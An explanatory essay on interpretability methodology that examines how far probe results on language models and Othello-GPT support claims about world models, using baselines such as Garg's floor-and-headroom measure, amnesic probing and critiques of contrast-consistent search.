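*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong if the input already reveals the property. Guessing roughly where "Iowa's Dallas County" is doesn't require a model of geography, and a probe that locates it may be relying on little more than the word "Iowa".

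That name comes from a well-known attempt to find a map inside a language model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) began with the dispute between the two camps, citing Bender and Koller for the view that language models learn only a mass of correlations and the Othello work for the view that they learn a world model. They presented their own results as evidence for a world model.

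They worked mainly with Llama-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the names of 39,585 places around the world, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines. For numerical targets like these, the usual score is

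$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the target}}.$$

A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The probe on the largest model, tested on names it hadn't seen in training, scored 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York. A nonlinear probe did little better, scoring 0.926 for the world. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but granted that a map alone is not a dynamic, causal world model.

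A sceptic who thinks the network learned only statistics about which words occur together could accept every one of those scores. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that earlier researchers had recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from such statistics, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. If nearby places tend to appear in the same sentences, a system that learned only these statistics could also contain a rough map. A readable map was therefore fairly probable whether or not the network learned anything more. The sceptic's view and the opposing one differ more over how the network organizes the coordinates and what it does with them.

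Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a sharper version of this worry. Suppose the network has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe trained on true coordinates could assign each country's latitude and longitude to its feature and place every city at the centre of its country. It would score well, but the geography would have come from the probe's training labels, and the network would represent only which country each place is in.

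Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target itself, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from the target's country. The probes tended to put unfamiliar countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography and the probe had memorized how to convert it into human coordinates. They noted that features for regions other than countries could still explain the pattern. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than chance.

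### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Neither test measured how much the spelling of a name reveals. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg proposed judging any probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, without the network's activations. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the whole input. A probe can show that the network contributed something only within the range between them, called the headroom.

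To define these for a numerical target $T$, let $O$ be the simple features and $I$ the full input. $\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance of $T$ that remains once $O$ is known, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The floor $\rho_O^2$ and the ceiling $\rho_I^2$ are

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

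A network computes its activations from the input, so no probe on those activations can beat the ceiling in the long run. A probe can fall below the floor, because the network may have discarded something that the simple features contain. If $R_H^2$ is the probe's score, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

The headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. Suppose the network has to infer some hidden quantity to know the target. If the target hardly depends on that quantity, the simple features already predict it well, so the floor rises. The ceiling falls if the input contains little information about the hidden quantity, because then nobody can predict the target well.

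Garg tested the method on small networks for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. Each network had to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, it had to infer how much their true effects differed, which the input didn't state. Garg probed for the total weight the studies should have received. The probe scored 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.40 on a different kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. $U$ was therefore similar on both, at 0.78 and 0.82, which means the network recovered about the same share of the available information, though the second kind of data contained less of it.

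For place names, Garg's simple features were counts of every run of two to four characters. Several standard prediction methods learned to guess coordinates from these counts, using the same names and the same division into training and test sets as Gurnee and Tegmark. For places around the world, the best of them reached a floor of 0.61. The published score for the largest model was 0.91, and Garg set the ceiling to 1, so

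$$U = \frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = \frac{0.30}{0.39} \approx 0.77.$$

Spelling can therefore account for about two-thirds of the raw score, but the probe still closes about 77% of the gap between that level and a perfect score. Results varied widely across the six datasets.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Probe score, 7B and 70B models | $U$, 7B and 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
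| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 and 0.83 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 and 0.89 | 0.75 and 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 and 0.75 | 0.21 and 0.54 |

In New York, many names contain a borough or a number that hints at the location. The smaller model's score of 0.22 is below the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the larger model's 0.36 is within it. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively best on this dataset, and suggested that big enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models might instead just make better use of hints in the names.

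A reader could not have told from the raw scores alone which claims were poorly supported. Headlines scored 0.56 with the smaller model and recovered only 21% of the headroom. Songs, films and books scored 0.79, the same as historical figures, but recovered 75% of the headroom, compared with 46% for historical figures.

### When the user's words give the answer away

Garg also examined the claim that a chatbot builds an internal model of its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat version of Llama-2. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, which the team took as evidence for the claim.

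A classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations did about as well.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The conversations were synthetic, written by language models that played users with given attributes and worked those attributes into what the users said. When Garg gave the classifier only the user's side of each conversation, its accuracy was still 91% to 98%. Accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90% when the classifier was trained on conversations written by one language model and tested on conversations written by another, so some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote them.

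$U$ is of little use here because the floor is 0.98, so one percentage point of accuracy changes $U$ by a half. Comparing the two scores directly makes more sense, but they are too close to tell the theories apart. A probe should have scored in the high nineties if the network had built a model of its user, but it could also have scored that high if the network had merely passed the user's words along.

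A probe score no higher than the wording allows is not evidence against a user model, because the wording would limit the score even if the network inferred a user's age and represented it in a form that controls its answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues also trained probes for steering the model, and comparing probe scores with the floor doesn't show whether that steering worked.

### What the floor depends on

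For language models, Garg's floor is looser than the formulas suggest. The letters of a place name usually identify the place, so a predictor with an atlas could get a nearly perfect score from spelling alone. Garg instead measured how much an ordinary prediction method can learn from spelling with only the probe's training examples. The headroom above that floor includes everything the model learned from other text. A high $U$ is therefore good evidence that the model supplied information about places, but it doesn't show that the model represents this information as a map. A network with one feature for each country could also score well above the spelling floor.

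A better spelling-based predictor would also raise the floor. If one scored 0.75 for world places, $U$ for the largest model would drop from 0.77 to $0.16/0.25$, or 0.64. However, a ceiling below 1 would be more realistic and would raise $U$. Garg therefore treats the values for published language-model probes as approximate.

The choice of simple features also matters, because different features are suited to different questions. For Othello, three increasingly detailed descriptions of the moves gave floors from 0.62 to about 0.80. Anyone who picks the features after seeing the probe score can make a finding look strong or weak. Garg advises researchers to state the target, the simple features and the full input before they look at probe scores, and to report several floors when no single floor is obviously right. Garg computed floors for the published probe scores years after they came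 out, so that part of the work lacked this protection, although character counts are a natural choice of feature for names.

Comparing a probe's score with the floor can also hide knowledge that the activations contain and the spelling does not. Suppose a probe on spelling and a probe on activations each score 0.35 for New York. Both probes may rely on the borough names, or the activations may contain real knowledge about some places but have lost details that the spelling preserves. An earlier method, conditional probing, can distinguish these cases. It gives the probe both the simple features and the activations, and measures the gain over the simple features alone. If the activations only repeat what is in the spelling, adding them does not improve the score.

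### Information that the network does not use

A probe can beat every sensible baseline by detecting information that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) produced this result in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose between the three answers.

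The researchers then probed the networks for tense, using other sentences in which it did vary. For one simple type of network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the network had learned from an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would have given 50%. The probe couldn't have reached 82.2% by memorizing verbs, because its test set contained none of the tense-marking words from its training set.

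Much of the information was there before the networks learned the task. Ravichander and colleagues had started them with pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word that another system had learned from a large body of text. In further tests on the ordinary training data, the same type of network had a tense score of 83.7% with pretrained embeddings and 60.1% with random starting numbers. Someone who had predicted that learning to reason about sentences would produce a representation of tense could have claimed success, even though most of the tense information came from the pretrained embeddings.

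Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the network's activations and checking whether performance gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Because any deletion may do some damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

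A probe could read detailed part-of-speech tags with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting them cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while the random deletion left it at 56.5%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But deleting that information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

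The finding about phrases applies to the part of the network that Elazar and colleagues altered, just before the final prediction. They suggested that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. In that test, BERT could also see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is small, but in the direction one would expect if BERT made some use of the boundaries.

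Deletion can also remove more than the target information. To remove information about grammatical dependencies, the method deleted 738 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage would have happened without targeting grammatical dependencies. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports the same overall result from a rerun of the original method, and tests two alternatives that should remove the target information more precisely.

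Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model prompts saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19", so that it would complete the decade. They could change the predicted decade in all the cases they showed by fixing the neuron at different values. This is causal evidence that the model uses some information about time, though it comes from one neuron and a few examples.

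The best-supported original claim is that Llama-2's activations contain information about where places are and when works appeared that goes well beyond the spelling of their names. The evidence that the model arranges places in a common geometry is weaker and comes mostly from the held-out countries. The scores for New York don't support the claim that the model has a map of the city. These results don't settle the dispute that Gurnee and Tegmark began with, because a sceptic can still attribute rich knowledge of locations to a great many correlations.

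### A different feature from the one in the claim

The researchers discussed so far had correct answers to train their probes on. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find out what a model represents as true without giving the probe any answers. This could be useful when a model outputs something false but internally represents the truth, or when people don't know the answer.

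Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

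$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term favors probes that assign one of the two statements a probability near 0. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way.

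The method was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after correcting for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy in their evaluations.

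They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new question. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the new method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This fitted the theory that a model can represent the right answer internally even when it outputs a wrong one.

A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now let a probe answer $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The loss becomes

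$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \left[\min(h, 1 - h)\right]^2 = 0 + 0 = 0.$$

The first term is 0 because $1 - (1 - h)$ is $h$. The second is 0 because one of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0. So a probe for the number of letters achieves the best possible loss, the same as a perfect probe for truth. In a second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues showed that any probe can be converted into one that sorts the questions in any other way, without changing a symmetrized version of the loss.

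The theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could compute those functions from a real model's activations or that training would find them. What training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see.

Researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked a model to judge film reviews as positive or negative. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, contrast-consistent search then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many of the training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point, it distinguished the two added words with 100% accuracy. Two other methods that also used no correct answers, but ignored the consistency condition, mostly picked out the added word too.

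A more natural distraction had a similar effect. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt in which a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. In another experiment, Alice answered example questions correctly except for those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. For new questions about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given.

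Farquhar and colleagues were careful about naming the feature they had found. They pointed out that the probe in the first Alice experiment might have represented Alice's opinion, or might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt. The results fit both explanations equally well.

The experiments don't invalidate the accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported. Farquhar and colleagues also got high scores for film reviews when they used ordinary prompts. But consistent answers are no longer enough to show that a probe has found the model's knowledge. The score also gave little support to the consistency theory in particular, because a method that ignores consistency was about 97% to 98% as effective in the original experiments. That method simply follows the direction in which the paired activations differ most.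 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to improve Burns and colleagues' method, says that their method implicitly assumed knowledge would be the most prominent feature left after the "Yes" and "No" had been subtracted.

### Truth that carries over to new statements

Training a probe with correct answers makes it easier to get it to detect truth, but it can still learn another property that matches the answers in its training data. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a linear direction in a model's activations. They trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on sets about other subjects, which is a good way to expose a coincidental match.

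Garg's floors show why those transfer tests are better evidence than high scores on a single set. A classifier that saw only the wording scored close to chance on most of the sets, but it reached 97% to 99% on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high probe score on those sets shows very little. When Garg trained the same classifier on both sets of number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish-English translation, its accuracy fell to 49%, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97% on the same transfer.

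| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probes, 13B and 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish-English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 and 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 and 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 and 0.55 |

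The first two transfers are strong evidence that the activations contain something more general than wording. The last two failed, at least in part. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the smaller model's 0.07 means its probe was almost always wrong, which takes as much information as being almost always right. The probe had learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in "larger than" statements and negatively in "smaller than" statements. Both successful probes had trained on a kind of statement together with its opposite, which would prevent them from relying on such a feature.

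The strength of the evidence for a "truth direction" depends on what data researchers used to train and test the probe, and the same is true of probes meant to detect deception. People could cite the 0.97 if they had expected models to represent truth, or the 0.07 if they had doubted it.

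## Othello-GPT: how the reading of one network kept changing

Probes for the board state in Othello are easier to judge than probes for truth in a language model. A short program can work out the correct board from the moves, so researchers can check every answer a probe gives, whereas nobody knows in advance what a language model's representation of truth should look like. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly studied the same small network, known as Othello-GPT, with its weights unchanged, and have revised their descriptions of what it learned several times.

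In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can flip many times in a game, so the player who placed a disc on a square may no longer own that square.

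### A board that linear probes could not read

In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether sequence prediction produces more than "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no causal model behind them. They cited Bender and Koller among those who thought this kind of training was inherently limited. They trained one version of their eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games between people. Most later work uses the version trained on random games.

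That version's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained the network again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

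They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The 1.7% error rate came from the seventh layer, where the same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on the untrained network. Linear probes did only slightly better on trained networks than on untrained ones. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

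Mitchell suspected that the nonlinear probe had worked out the board from a compressed list of moves. The result from the untrained network partly answers her suspicion. That network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe performed poorly on them, so it couldn't compute the board from just any encoding of the moves. Training might still have produced an encoding that made the board easier to compute without representing the board itself.

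The interventions were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe reported a black disc there. If $B'$ is the altered board, $p_\theta(x)$ the probe's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between the two, each small step was

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is how one would normally train a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the activations change. They repeated the edit in later layers, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it.

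Olah and Ng praised the result after it was published, so their praise can't show what they had expected. However, anyone who knew the 2021 study that Li and colleagues built on already had reason to think a network could track an Othello board. In that study, Toshniwal and others trained networks on chess moves and inferred from the networks' predictions that they seemed to track the board. But they did not look at the form of any internal representation.

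### Mine and theirs

Many interpretability researchers assume that networks represent features as directions in their activations, so that a feature's value can be computed as a weighted sum of those activations. The failure of the linear probes made the Othello network look like a counterexample, so it mattered even to people with no stake in the debate over world models.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes reaching the opposite conclusion in about two and a half days of work. He noticed neurons active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse colours on even-numbered moves. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. That makes sense for a network that predicts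 both players' moves, since swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

A little algebra shows why this defeated the original linear probes. Let $m$ be $1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $mp = 1$. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $p$ as separate directions. A linear probe for colour would need a score $\alpha m + \beta p + \gamma$ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two kinds of black disc require

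$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0,$$

which add up to $\gamma > 0$. The two kinds of white disc require

$$\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0,$$

which add up to $\gamma < 0$. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, although a small nonlinear probe can do so easily. Nanda suspected that this was what Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had done.

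Nanda trained linear probes separately on odd and even moves, and their accuracy was nearly perfect. He left out the first and last few moves of each game, which he said made his task somewhat easier than the original. Mitchell gives 99.5% as the later published accuracy for probes that label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty".

Editing the network also became simpler. Nanda reversed the sign of one coordinate after the fourth layer, instead of adjusting all the activations step by step, and the predicted moves changed to match. He called this the weakest part of his investigation, because he had looked at individual cases rather than testing systematically, and sometimes had to tune the size of the edit. Moves that the edit made legal also got less probability than ordinary legal moves. In his example, a move's probability rises from about 0.002% to 2% (a log probability of −11 to −4), while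 ordinary legal moves usually get about 14% (−2).

Mitchell's suspicion was partly right. The nonlinear probe probably did compute something that the network had not represented directly, but only the last step, converting "mine" to "black". The network itself tracked the flips, which is harder. She writes that the new result made her rethink her position.

### Who had expected a linear representation

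Nanda's best guess was that networks generally use linear representations, and he expected that the probe in this case was computing the board from simpler linear features. But he says the successful interventions by Li and colleagues had seemed to him moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation, which would have overturned many of his beliefs. He wrote this after he knew the answer but, like Mitchell, he reports a doubt that later evidence counted against.

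He also reports better evidence that the matter was open. Olah had "pre-registered" the prediction that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was really nonlinear. Olah was right, and Wattenberg went on to co-write the paper on the linear representation with Nanda and Andrew Lee. However, Nanda heard about the discussion second-hand and gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much the result should have changed an observer's beliefs.

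Nanda calls his result "moderate evidence" that networks learn linear representations in practice, but in his summary he writes more enthusiastically that it shows the "real predictive power" of the hypothesis. The cautious judgment is easier to defend, because supporters could have kept the general hypothesis whatever the outcome. If black-and-white labels fail, they can look for other labels that work, and if none turn up, they can say that nobody has found the right ones yet. Olah's prediction about this particular probe was riskier, and it is reassuring that a single natural relabelling worked for the whole board and also made editing easier.

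The linear result was not a comparable test of whether sequence prediction produces world models. Nanda was already convinced that it could, and he says his work only slightly strengthens Li and colleagues' evidence.

### A large collection of local rules

In mid-2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created published a blog post called "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag Of Heuristics". They accepted that the activations encode the board and asked how the network computes it. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they found many independent rules, each about a small part of the board.

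One neuron's activation represents the rule that if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "yours". These four squares are side by side in a row, starting at the edge of the board. A disc placed on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4. If it does, D4 holds either another trapped disc or the disc at the other end of the trap. Either way, the player who just moved now owns all three squares, so the player about to move would call them "yours".

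But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move. The disc on A4 might have trapped discs only along a column or a diagonal, leaving the row unchanged. Or it might have trapped only B4 against a disc already on C4, which would leave the owner of D4 undecided. The neuron would then push the board representation in the wrong direction, and other neurons would have to outweigh it. Another neuron represents the rule that B4 is empty if it does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. The students found that such rules sometimes contradict each other but almost always produce the right board when the network adds up their effects. They conjectured that the network has no "crisp algorithm with a short description length" for deciding who owns a square.

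This let a sceptic say that the network's internal board might be accurate, and its predictions might depend on that board, but that the network seemed to derive the board from many local regularities. Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles. She notes that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer-reviewed the post.

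In his 2023 post, Nanda had mentioned "a bunch of dumb heuristics" as a less demanding alternative to a board representation, one that would play much worse. The students concluded that heuristics could produce the board representation itself. Nanda had also wondered how the network calculated the board in about five layers. A person would update the board after each move, but the network has a fixed number of layers and must calculate the board at every point in the game at once. Many rules working side by side are one possible explanation, but he didn't forecast it.

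Later researchers have summarized the post in different ways. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite it as showing that the network's world model is fragmented. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite it for finding a circuit that carries out the game's flipping rule, in which a neuron responds to a trapping move and updates the board. Both descriptions can be true. The neuron for A4 carries out part of the flipping rule, but imperfectly and for only one row. A reader can therefore cite it as evidence that the network contains the rules of Othello or that it contains a patchwork, depending on what they wanted or expected to find.

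### What carries over to other rules and other networks

If the network had learned only tricks for standard Othello, it might need a separate set for each variant of the game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training networks on pairs of games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, the starting position is different, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third follows the normal rules but scrambles the vocabulary, so that the token for one square stands for another.

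For each pair, they compared the directions that linear probes used to read the two boards. With the first variant, the cosine similarity was about 0.95, where 1 means the directions are identical. With the disappearing discs, it was about 0.67, but edits made with the standard Othello probe still worked nearly as well on that game as edits made with its own probe.

With the scrambled vocabulary, the similarity was 0.03. Chawla and colleagues then looked for a single rotation to align the two sets of directions. The best rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. They also rotated activations from a standard game and let the network continue from there. When they did this at any layer but the last, the network almost perfectly predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game. They concluded that the shared structure is abstract and not tied to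 particular tokens.

This counts against one part of the sceptical reading, Mitchell's inference from the 2024 heuristics post that the network's board representation was specific to one version of Othello. Separate surface statistics for each game would give no reason to expect the same board representation in both. But the experiments compare finished board representations, while the post was about how a network computes them, and a collection of local rules could produce results in a shared format. The networks had also trained on 20 million games of each kind, whereas Mitchell's example of abstraction was adapting to something new, such as a 10×10 board.

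In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the result depended on the type of network. They trained seven networks, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With 2 million games, their error rates were still between about 8% and 17%, so anyone forecasting that such networks would learn legal play would have needed to specify the amount of training data.

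Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one network's activations to another's instead of using probes. For GPT-2 and Bart, the average similarity after mapping was 93.1 out of 100 when they gave the method matched activations from the same games, and 91.3 without them. They also report accuracies of up to 99% for what they call unsupervised grounding, which means identifying positions on the board without being given the link between tokens and squares. This is a different measurement from the 99.5% for linear probes.

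They regard their results as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes, and as a counterexample to claims by Bender and Koller. They also say that negative results would have suggested that the earlier evidence was an artefact of probing, so they identified an outcome that would have counted against the hypothesis. But their comparison has its own weakness, because it used activations from the last layer, just before the prediction, and all the networks had learned to predict the same legal moves. The networks might look alike at that layer even if they had reached the answer in different ways.

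In another of their tests, the networks had to produce two moves in a row, and the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second prediction were as reliable as the first, the rate should have stayed below about 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that the networks are bad at looking ahead. The increase could also have come from the networks' own moves leading to positions they predict badly, or from some other difference between the two tests.

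### How much of the board is just placement

The probe scores also needed a better comparison than the untrained network. In October 2026, Garg calculated baselines for Othello using features that record which player placed each disc but don't account for flips. A predictor using only these features classified 80% of squares correctly, compared with 46% by chance.

| Labels and probe | Floor without flips | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
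|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Mine, theirs or empty; linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a predictor that ignores flipping, the central rule of the game. Li and colleagues' own best linear probe, at 79.6%, was also no better than that predictor. Their original caution about linear probes was therefore justified, and it would have been wrong to cite 80% accuracy as evidence that the network represents the board. The 0.99 for "mine" and "theirs" is far higher than placement alone can explain, which means that the network itself represents the effect of the flips.

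For a nonlinear probe on black and white, Garg reports that it recovered 45% of the headroom. With a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 1, this implies an accuracy of about 0.89, well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues had achieved. Their published score would recover about 91%:

$$\frac{0.983 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} \approx 0.91.$$

The two figures describe the same network through different probes, so the 45% reflects Garg's probe at least as much as the network. The comparison with the floor also doesn't settle Mitchell's original objection, since a powerful probe might simulate the flips itself. The linear result is a much stronger answer to that objection.

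### Where the board breaks down

Othello-GPT has one version trained on championship games and another trained on random games. People often write about them as a single network, but the championship version performs much worse on some tests. A 2024 study by Vafa and others, summarized by Cao and colleagues, tested whether each version treats two move sequences that lead to the same board as equivalent. The championship version would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves. The version trained on random games had neither problem.

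Cao and colleagues infer that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly, while the network probably relies on memorized statistics. But in Li and colleagues' tests, the championship version chose illegal moves about 5% of the time, and the best probe misread more than 9% of squares. A careful reader could have seen from these figures that this version represented the board less well. Together, the two versions support the more modest claim that what a network learns about a game depends heavily on the games it learns from.

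Cao and colleagues studied how the random-game version handles three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip, and playing a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The total probability the network gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This doesn't conflict with the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the network's top choice.

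Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation, each of which had its own direction. A network trained to predict legal moves can be expected to represent which moves are legal, but the separate directions go beyond that. The researchers also built a detector that used no labels and measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal move as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers leave open whether any of this affects the network's predictions.

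In the harshest tests so far, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess games and had a program play White against them, using only legal moves to try to force an illegal reply. They call a network sound if no legal sequence can make it choose an illegal move, and none of theirs was sound. Against one network trained on 10 million random games, a program that chose moves to maximize the chance of an illegal reply succeeded in 97.2% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves.

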